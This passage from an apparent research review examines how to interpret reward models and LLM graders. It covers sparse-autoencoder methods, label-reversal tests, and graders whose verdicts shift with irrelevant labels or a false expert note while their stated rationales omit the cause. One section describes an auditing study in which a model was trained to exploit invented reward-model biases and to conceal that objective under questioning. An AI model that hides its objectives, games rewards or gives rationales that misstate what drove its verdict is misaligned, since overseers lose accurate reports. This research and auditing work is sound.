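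This kind of test is much easier to run on a reward model than on people. Anyone with the reward model can shorten a response and get a new score in seconds, but nobody can go back to thousands of annotators and ask how they would have voted on the shorter version. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar counterfactual tests to filter explanations of a reward model's scores. From 50 pairs of responses, it arrived at six ways a policy might exploit one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. Fifty pairs is a small sample, so there may well be others.

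Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from people's choices when the feature didn't cause them. Even an accidental correlation is therefore enough to show what a dataset might teach, but predicting how a finished reward model will score an unusual response requires the counterfactual test.

### Scoring every one-token answer

All of these methods work from a sample of comparisons, and a reward model may behave strangely on text outside the sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by asking a narrow question. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 answers for each model built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for each model built on Meta's Llama 3.

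Two models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One put "love", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first. Its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" came second from last. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity groups appear too often in the rejected examples of safety data, so the model learns to penalise the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although for positively worded questions this effect weakened once the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

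They then compared the models with the public by having each model score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked through 1.8 million pairwise votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the public and 0.55 between two models. This means that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78 percent of the time, and a model and the public did so about 65 percent of the time. The public ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. Five of the models put "Unconditional love" first, and another put "Sports bra" first.

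The 78 percent figure is only roughly comparable to ARGO's 76 percent, because ranking concepts is a very different task from comparing chat responses. But if two separately trained reward models often agree that much, a rubric that agrees with one of them 76 percent of the time may mostly describe what reward models have in common.

Movva and colleagues object that it's unclear how far results from one-word answers extend to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also searched for longer high-scoring answers with an algorithm that swaps tokens step by step. The highest-scoring answers it found were often ungrammatical strings about love, some with emoji, which a trained policy would be unlikely to write. The algorithm also needs the model's gradients, so it requires access to the model's internals. Even so, finding a single word near the bottom of 128,000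 is a precise result that anyone with the same model can reproduce without a grader.

Researchers can also test for particular faults. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user across five recent reward models. It also found that an answer's position affects its score, and that the models systematically raised or lowered scores according to how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing style. This style bias would be hard to put into a rubric, and a grader would have trouble applying it.

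### Whether an edit reaches the policy

Sodhi and colleagues state two main limits of ARGO. It learns one rubric for a whole domain, which can be too coarse when the domain covers things as different as sales reports and legal documents. They suggest combining shared criteria with others that depend on the prompt. More seriously, they say it is unclear how reliably anyone can remove an unwanted criterion from the rubric and get a better policy as a result. The researchers propose testing this by editing the rubric, training a policy against a grader that uses the edited version, and measuring whether the targeted behaviour improves without new faults. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

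The test would also replace the reward model with the grader and its rubric. Developers would lose the unexplained 24 percent, which may include both unwanted quirks and useful judgement. They could instead keep the reward model and use the rubric to decide what new data to collect, but then the rubric would not affect the reward model until someone retrained it.

Movva and colleagues tried this kind of repair on a reward model. They took the LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 labels, and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, to 46.2 percent, while its accuracy on the other questions changed by no more than the margin of error. Their description had therefore identified data that made the reward model unsafe.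 They did not go on to train a policy. *RewardExplainer* used its six mechanisms to create training data for three reward models, which then did better on two tests of resistance to superficial cues and largely kept their general ability.

Developers can train a policy on extracted criteria, as AutoRule did. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) turns preference pairs into a single rubric and uses it as a reward for multimodal generation. Neither tests whether removing a criterion removes the behaviour it rewards.

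*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does test the effect of edits, though on a model of one person's preferences. After participants chose between two films or two actions in a moral dilemma, the software displayed what it had inferred about them, for example that they loved emotional depth, and let them correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, using the corrections improved predictions of choices outside the model's training data.

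These edits could be made to specific parts of the preference model because it was a weighted sum over ten named dimensions. Chat responses are harder to describe this way. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for them captured 6 percent of the variation in the responses' embeddings, compared with roughly 14 to 17 percent for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible set of 15 directions would have captured about seven times as much, but those directions have no names. The figure is low partly because the calculation pairs responses at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in topic.

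## The case for looking inside a learned reward model

The researchers in the film experiment named its dimensions in advance, but nobody does this for a chat reward model. Interpretability researchers argue that they can find out what such a model bases its scores on by reading the network's intermediate values. The network computes its scores from these values, whereas a rubric distilled from its choices can only predict the scores.

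### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a reward model reads a response, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept a person would recognise. It might rise for computer code, sarcasm and French place names. The usual explanation is that the network uses far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers. Only a few concepts are present in any one token's activations, which are roughly the sum of those concepts' patterns.

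A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i f_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

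Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $f_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $M$ is the number of features. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns to minimize the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}$.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values 1.2 and 1.7, the offset is zero, and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With the pattern (1, 0), its best reconstruction is (1.2, 0), which has a squared error of 2.89. With the pattern (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2, it reconstructs (1.2, 1.6), which has a squared error of 0.01. If activations like these are common, training will produce a pattern close to the second one.

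The objective does not refer to concepts, people or rewards. Researchers hope that limiting the number of active features will push each feature towards a single recognisable meaning, and it often seems to. Zhang and colleagues, who used an autoencoder to build a reward model, concede that this result is not guaranteed.

### SARM: a score made of features

Their model, SARM, has the autoencoder built in. They first trained the autoencoder on the activations of Meta's Llama 3 models as they read about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the middle layer, and only the last token of each sentence, where they expected the network to represent the meaning of the sentence and not just of one word. In the larger version, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The researchers then discarded every layer above the middle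 and gave each feature a single weight:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i$$

They trained the weights and the remaining layers on an ordinary preference dataset with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so they needed no ratings of separate qualities such as accuracy or tone. The resulting reward is a weighted sum like the one in Rule Based Rewards, but it has no separate helpfulness score, so all of it breaks down into weighted features.

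To find out what the features mean, the researchers ran the finished model on a new dataset, collected the texts that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. The table shows four of the features they present.

| Feature | GPT-4o's description | Weight | One text that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A chemistry solution ending in a boxed answer |
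| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A bar joke about nationalities |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

The signs are sensible, but some of the feature names are doubtful. Suppose a response ends with "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", a polite sign-off that has nothing to do with ethics, and feature 60427 has a strength of 500 (an invented figure). The feature certainly contributes 0.35 to the reward, but an inspector who trusted its name would conclude that the model had rewarded ethical conduct, when it may have rewarded a stock phrase. One sentence about reusable code is also an example for both "calculations and programming" and another feature described as "general advice", so a single quality can earn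 reward under two names.

In Rule Based Rewards, people define "judgemental language" in advance, so the uncertainty is whether the grader applies the definition correctly. SARM gives each feature an exact strength and weight, but it is uncertain what the feature means. An inspector could correct a bad name by reading more examples, but a response can have up to 192 active features, so checking one score can take a lot of reading. SARM's advantage is that it can contain a feature nobody would have thought to write down, such as a reward for polite sign-offs.

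The layers that decide how strongly a feature fires are still as unreadable as a grader's. The researchers also kept training those layers after fixing the encoder, so the encoder now receives activations slightly different from those it was trained on. They rightly waited until after this training to name the features, but they don't report whether the autoencoder could still reconstruct the new activations.

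### What the readable score cost

The larger SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The closest comparison is probably a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, whose preference data SARM used. It scored 71.8, and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not reduce quality.

That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. SARM differs from the other models in more than its autoencoder, and the paper doesn't include a plain reward model built on the same half of Llama 3. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, which suggests that the features learned from web text help. The two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored only 62.5 and 64.2. The safest reading is that a reward model of this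 kind can be competitive, but that nobody has measured the sparse layer's effect.

The researchers also tested whether they could edit the reward. They found the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in a safety dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored RewardBench 2 again. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution for all other responses barely moved. That second group pooled the rejected responses to the safety prompts with all the non-safety responses, so a rise in the rejected responses' scores would be hard to see. If the edit raised scores for preferred and rejected responses equally, it would not make the reward any safer. The researchers did not train a policy on the edited reward, so the question left open for edited rubrics is open here too.

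### SAFER: using features to find influential data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model intact and use an autoencoder to study it from outside. They trained small reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations and measured how much more active each feature was in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones:

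$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the feature's total strength over all the preferred responses, $h_i^-$ is its total over the rejected ones, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ across features. The constant stops a rarely active feature from getting an extreme score. If $C$ is 1,000, a feature with $h_i^+ = 800$ and $h_i^- = 200$ scores 0.3.

GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. On a separate random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then gave every comparison in the dataset a safety score. For each response, they added up the activations of features that are more active in preferred responses, subtracted those of features that are more active in rejected ones, and divided by length.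 The safety score is the difference between the results for the two responses.

They tested the features by reversing the labels on the comparisons with the highest safety scores and training a new reward model on the altered data. If the features identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety, a few reversals should make it much worse on safety and little worse on anything else. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after they reversed 5 percent of the labels, chosen in different ways.

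| How the researchers chose the labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o mini's ratings of the comparisons | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the labels of comparisons that the features identified reduced accuracy most on safety and not at all on chat. Reversing only 0.5 percent of the labels, roughly 500 comparisons, cut safety accuracy to 83.1. The larger model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the features track something that matters to the reward model, and more evidence than most interpretability work offers. The features also identified influential comparisons that GPT-4o mini missed when given the same text, though a stronger model with a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

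Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. Deleting the 4 percent of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Further deletions did not improve it. Reversing 0.5 percent of labels at random had also improved the smaller model by 0.9 points, so part of these gains could be noise.

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues multiplied one safety feature in the reward model by five while the model scored 20 safety comparisons and 20 ordinary ones. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety comparisons and 0.02 in the others. This experiment directly tests whether the feature affects the score, and it would be worth repeating for all 32 features.

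### When the name and the sign disagree

The top-ranked feature in SAFER, number 1472, is more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, yet GPT-4o describes it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Feature 11702 is more active in rejected responses, even though GPT-4o and a human annotator both describe it as concerned with avoiding harm and promoting respect.

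One example for feature 11702 suggests an explanation. A user asks for tips on how to backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response gives the tips, and the rejected one refuses because the activity is not "safe or positive". The feature may respond to any cautious language, including needless refusals. Feature 1472 may likewise respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that mentions the harm. If so, both features would be useful to the reward model but badly named.

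The sabotage test can't detect this kind of mistake, because the procedure uses GPT-4o only to decide whether a feature is relevant to safety and takes the direction from the data. A feature with a completely misleading description would work just as well, so the test is evidence for the features but not for the descriptions an inspector would read.

The mistake could still do damage during data cleaning. Among the comparisons with negative safety scores, one is clearly mislabeled, because the preferred response explains how to misuse someone's personal information without getting caught. In another, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. That label is right, and comparisons like it teach a reward model not to refuse harmless requests. Deleting too many of them would repeat the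 accident at OpenAI that Mu and colleagues describe, in which the data rarely marked refusals as wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest that deleting more data removes rare boundary cases. A developer using this method would want to read the deleted comparisons and measure over-refusal as well as safety.

### A quality signal that was mostly completeness

A feature can also separate good responses from bad ones for an uninteresting reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from reinforcement learning runs and trained an autoencoder on an open model's activations for them, hoping to find features of good reasoning.

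They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 across all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually distinguished the two groups and mapped those into two dimensions. This apparent initial success is weak evidence on its own, because the groups will differ on features that were selected for differing between them.

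The researchers then checked how much they could predict without the activations. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one, so 0.5 is chance.

- A simple classifier that counts words and phrases in the text reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out responses.
- Three facts about the form of the response reached 0.70: its length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether it contained a boxed answer.
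- Length alone reached 0.60.

A boxed answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward responses and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward responses and 453 for low-reward ones. Much of what looked like good reasoning was the presence of a finished answer. An existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the two groups at all, so the 0.79 result came from fitting an autoencoder to these responses.

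Nagilla and colleagues' study is small. They ran each experiment once, and the 0.70 has a spread of 0.20. The activations also came from a general language model, not a reward model. Still, the warning applies to both earlier methods. Two of the three published examples for SARM's "calculations and programming" feature end with a boxed answer, so the feature may detect mathematics, or it may detect that a response has reached a conclusion. If it detects conclusions, a policy could earn the reward by boxing a wrong answer. A first test would be to check the feature's strength after replacing the 247 in the chemistry example with another number, and a second would be to compare its strength with and without the solution's last line.

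SAFER is better protected because it intervenes, by reversing labels and amplifying a feature, rather than only measuring a difference. It also divides its comparison scores by length. But it picks its candidate features by the same kind of contrast, so a feature that responds to safe-sounding form could be mistaken for one that responds to safety.

### Auditing from the trained policy

An auditor can also start from the policy and work back towards the reward. In the best-known exercise of this kind, an auditing game run at Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original procedure and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download.

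The model's objective was to please reward models, even where their preferences were absurd. It first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and responses that state a country's population in brackets. Further training rewarded the model for acting on most of the biases. The researchers held back a few to test whether the behaviour would generalise, and it did. Another invented bias was that reward models give very low scores to any response that acknowledges flaws in training. A model that pursues high rewards therefore has a reason to conceal this objective, and the researchers trained it to do so under questioning.

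*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of the four teams failed to uncover the objective, even after tens of hours of work. In the original game, prompting the model to write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4 percent. Both rates are close to zero for the replica, so it is harder to question than the original.

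Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an off-the-shelf autoencoder and found one feature, number 30277, that fires where the model acts on a bias, such as by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending a film. It also fires on the documents that taught the biases. In the original Llama, however, the feature mostly responds to chemistry and technology, with some machine learning, so looking up its usual meaning would not help much. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that did not already know the answer.

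### Two later methods

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, got the replica to describe its own behaviour. They trained a small set of extra weights, which they switch on only after the model answers, to have it review its own response and mark it pass or fail. The training examples covered problems such as exaggerated confidence and fabricated statistics, but none of the 52 biases.

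| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The replica without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 reading the same responses | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The replica with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The difference between the last two rows overstates what the replica's inner knowledge contributes, because ordinary Llama 3.3 had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are more convincing because they often named the exact bias, and sometimes a fictional Oxford study from the training documents, which no outsider could infer from the response. When the researchers switched on the extra weights in an empty conversation and told the model to talk about itself, it often wrote that it had the biases and listed some of them. When asked about its behaviour in languages other than English, it listed several more, including asking for tips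 in German.

Dietz and colleagues also estimated how much such reviews depend on surface cues by pairing responses with the wrong instructions and measuring how far accuracy fell. It fell by 9.2 points when a model reviewed its own responses, and by 4.5 points when a model was trained and tested on another model's responses, which it had no inner record of writing. By that rough measure, surface cues account for about half of the effect. The experiment used a much smaller model and different problems, so the proportion may not carry over to the game.

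Diff Mining doesn't ask the model anything. For each possible next token $v$ after a piece of text $x$, it subtracts the original model's raw score, or *logit*, from the trained model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{trained}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The researchers do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, note the 100 tokens that gained most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. A token can gain a lot without becoming likely enough for the model to write it, so the method can detect traces that never reach the output. On the replica, the top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum" and "decimal", and Kocher and colleagues matched the list to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish texts also brought up colour words, which match an invented preference for colour words in Spanish responses.

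The researchers already had the list of biases when they made these matches. "Chocolate" is a strong hint that something is odd about recipes, but few people would infer from "aluminum" and "atomic" that the model tends to put atomic numbers in brackets. An auditor gets a list of places to look, which is still more useful than guessing.

### From a policy back to a reward model

All of these results concern a policy. The 52 biases were false beliefs about reward models that the researchers taught to the policy, and no reward model actually had them. In the replication, the "reward" that guided further training was a language model's count of how many biases a response applied. Recovering the biases shows that an auditor can sometimes find out what a policy has learned about its reward, which is different from finding out what a reward model computes.

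The way the policy learned the biases probably made the task easier, too. The synthetic documents described each bias in plain words, so the policy had a description to repeat once the extra weights led it to disclose them. A policy that drifted towards longer answers under a real reward model might have no such description stored, and its review of its own response might be no better than a guess. However, the policy had also been trained to conceal its biases, which made the task harder, and a developer's own policy would not normally have had that training.

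Auditing a reward model directly should be easier in some respects. Anyone who suspected the preference for chocolate could add it to a recipe and score both versions, without having to question a model trained to deny the preference. They would still have to think of testing for chocolate, so the two approaches could work together. A developer could run Diff Mining on a policy before and after reinforcement learning, use the tokens that gained most to identify suspected biases, and test each one by editing responses and scoring them again with the reward model. This would miss any bias that the policy had not yet learned to exploit, and it could be done only after the training run. SARM and SAFER don't need a policy, so a developer could use them before training starts and make the same edits to test whether a feature's label is accurate.

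## Do a grader's stated reasons reflect its scores?

Editing a response and scoring it again can test a grader's rationale as well as a feature's label. In the basic experiment, researchers take two responses to the same prompt, attach an invented fact to each, such as the year it was written, and ask the grader which response is better and why. Then they swap the facts, leave the responses unchanged and ask again. Suppose the grader prefers whichever response has the more recent date, and explains both times that the winner is clearer. Since the responses are the same both times, the date changed the verdict, not clarity, and the rationale doesn't mention the date.

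The experiment measures how closely the verdicts follow the label and how often the rationales mention it. If the verdicts follow the label but the rationales rarely mention it, an inspector who reads the rationales will miss something that affects the reward.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models answered questions with the correct answer included in the prompt as a hint. The models often followed the hint, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. The paper also reports a similar test on graders.

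### A date that moves the verdict

The experiment used two graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two sets of 100 pairs of responses. One set came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and the other from LitBench, a collection of short stories. Each response came with a sentence about its date (1950 or 2025) or its source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown). The grader returned the number of the response it judged better and a brief reason.

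On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Every response carried each date once, so the invented date explains why the "2025" response won 65 percent of the time on average. Neither grader mentioned a label in any condition. In their rationales, they credited the winners with qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

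*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covers six graders and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It reports the same 30-point shift for GPT-4o, again with no mention of the date. The paper calls this figure the verdict shift rate but defines it in two ways. The text defines it as the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels are swapped, while the table captions define it as the difference between the two selection rates, here 72 minus 42. The tables must use the second definition, because some of their values are negative and a share can't be negative.

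The two definitions can give different answers. If 35 verdicts followed the new date and 5 followed the old one, 40 verdicts would have changed, but the difference between the selection rates would still be 30 points. So a shift of 30 points means the date decided at least 30 of the 100 pairs.

The table shows the results for date labels for five of the six graders. Shifts are in percentage points.

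| Grader | Explanations: shift | Explanations: rationales that mention the date | Stories: shift | Stories: rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth grader, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the date on either dataset.

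Other labels also had large effects. On the stories, Qwen3-235B shifted by 74 points towards the response whose author was labelled "educated" and mentioned education in 13 percent of its rationales. When GPT-4o judged explanations, it shifted by 18 points towards an "expert" over an unknown source and never mentioned the expert. Gender labels had small effects that pointed in different directions for different graders. Across all labels, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations, but only about 2 percent of rationales for stories mentioned the label, compared with 10 percent for explanations. Graders therefore followed the labels more, and mentioned them less, on stories, where quality is harder to define. This is a problem for rewards on open-ended writing, where developers most need a grader's judgement.

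### Mentioning a label without following it

Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date more often than the other graders, in about half of their rationales for explanations, but this may be weak evidence that they were reporting its influence on their verdicts. On the same dataset, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 percent of its rationales and Qwen in 46 percent, yet the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points. Shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that these two graders often repeat whatever the prompt contains.

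The measure is also hard to interpret because Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions of the label across all rationales, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. They suggest that an ideal grader would have few verdict shifts and, where relevant, a moderate or high rate of mentions. But a grader that ignores the date has no reason to mention it. An inspector needs separate mention rates for cases where the label decided the verdict and cases where it didn't.

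Only a rate of zero avoids this problem. GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its rationales, so it can't have mentioned it in the 30 or more pairs that the date decided. But 30 pairs is a small sample. If GPT-4o mentioned the date in 10 percent of such cases, it would still go 30 cases without a mention about one time in 25. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o usually leaves the date out, and weaker evidence that it always does.

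### New reasons for the same verdict

A label can also change a grader's rationale without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this by having five open graders of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of their experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so there was little reason to prefer either summary.

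They labelled the summaries by their supposed origin, a language model or an older program that copies sentences from the source. They then selected the pairs where the labels had not changed the verdict, and compared the explanation that the grader wrote without labels to the one it wrote with them. They turned each explanation into an embedding vector and measured the distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ as

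$$\delta(a,b) = \frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}$$

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The reported values are 0.75 to 0.81 for all five graders, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the graders substantially rewrote their explanations.

Those values are suspiciously high. A distance of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine of −0.5, which would make the two explanations less alike than unrelated texts. That is implausible when both discuss the same two summaries. The paper also measures the share of explanations that change by more than a set threshold, and the values would make more sense as that share. The explanations probably do change, but it is unclear by how much.

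A grader may also reword its explanation whenever the prompt changes, without changing its reasons. The study has no control, such as a harmless change to the instructions, to show how much rewording this causes. A more telling test is whether the new explanation leans towards the label. By the researchers' measure, most did not. The share that did was about 43 percent for Mistral 7B, 25 to 35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 10 percent or less for the other three graders.

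Any grader that has to give a reason will find it hard to explain a choice between near-identical summaries. In the simplest version of the prompt, the graders never declared a tie, although the instructions allowed it, so they had to justify choosing between two texts that people couldn't tell apart. Their reasons may be more consistent when one response is clearly better, but close calls are common in reinforcement learning because the responses in a group all come from the same policy. The rationale for a close call may be just one of several that the grader could have written for the same verdict.

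### Criteria first or evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested two ways of making graders more careful. Criterion-guided prompting tells the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides. In Proof-Before-Preference, the grader first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. After that, the notes can't be changed. The grader then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and a sum of the scores determines the winner.

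The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on the paraphrased summaries. The labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to the older program.

| Procedure | First summary chosen, no labels | First summary chosen, with labels | Ties, no labels | Ties, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 470 | 860 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria first | 110 | 660 | 804 | 198 |
| Evidence fixed first | 37 | 42 | 924 | 920 |

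Without labels, the criteria seemed to help, because the grader recognised about 80 percent of the pairs as ties. With labels, most of those ties became wins for the answer labelled as a language model's. The labels shifted a net 550 of 1,000 verdicts, compared with 390 for the grader that gave only a verdict. Fixing the evidence first almost eliminated the shift.

The researchers then changed the summaries themselves. They padded one with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone with the same facts. Their main measure is the share of all movement that goes towards the altered summary:

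$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{altered}})}{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{altered}})+\max(0,\Delta_{\text{other}})+\max(0,\Delta_{\text{tie}})}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the probability of that outcome. For padding, the criterion-guided graders scored 0.90 to 0.97, the direct graders 0.35 to 0.70, and the graders with fixed evidence 0.00 to 0.18. A score near 1 can describe a small change. If the padded summary's share of verdicts rises from 10 to 20 percent and the shares of both other outcomes fall, the score is 1, although only a tenth of the verdicts changed.

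The actual shifts towards the padded summary were 9 to 14 points with criteria, 4 to 11 points with a direct verdict and at most 2 points with fixed evidence. Assertive wording produced almost the same figures. Criteria also made the explanations worse by the researchers' measure. For padding, 48 to 70 percent of the explanations given with criteria treated the added wordiness as a merit or otherwise matched it, compared with 30 to 55 percent for direct verdicts and 15 to 26 percent with fixed evidence.

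This result weakens the case for named criteria, but it applies to only some of the methods that use them. The criterion-guided prompt lists four broad qualities and asks for one overall verdict, so it is closer to the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tried than to the narrow yes-or-no checks in Rule Based Rewards. A grader could plausibly mistake padding for completeness, or assertiveness for fluency. Padding or assertiveness would do little to change its answer to a question such as whether a response contains an apology.

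Some of the protection that fixed evidence offers also comes from ties. With that procedure, the graders declared ties on 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled pairs. Ties were correct for these summaries, but whole-point scores added with equal weights will often tie even when a grader slightly prefers one text. A label has no effect unless it moves some criterion by a full point, so the procedure may round off small influences without removing them. Ties also give the trainer nothing to learn from, because only score differences within a group affect the policy.

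A test on summaries of clearly different quality would show whether the procedure still picks the better one. Tapwal and colleagues compared the language model's summaries with those of the older program, and the graders chose the language model's almost every time, but the paper doesn't separate these results by procedure. It also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, covers only summarisation, and contradicts itself about which summary the deliberately swapped labels favour. The ordering of the three procedures is consistent enough across five graders to take seriously, but the sizes of the differences are less certain.

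### Graders that can check the facts

A grader that can look things up might be harder to sway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that evaluate AI agents on tasks such as moving records into a database. The grader reads a log of the agent's actions and can also run code, query the database or open web pages before deciding whether the agent succeeded. For the pass-or-fail verdicts, an automatic check established the right answer without any grader.

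Each grader judged about 980 completed tasks three times, and the majority verdict counted as its judgment. The graders then repeated this with a false note in the prompt claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The table pools the five datasets.

| Grader | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Accuracy when the note is always wrong |
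|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

The grader that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned 8 percent of correct verdicts overall. So the tendency to follow a label extends beyond the 2024 and 2025 models in the earlier studies, and it also affects graders that can check the facts.

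The rationales reveal the influence in some cases but not others. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The grader found all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." That rationale is faithful, and readers can see from it that the verdict is wrong and why.

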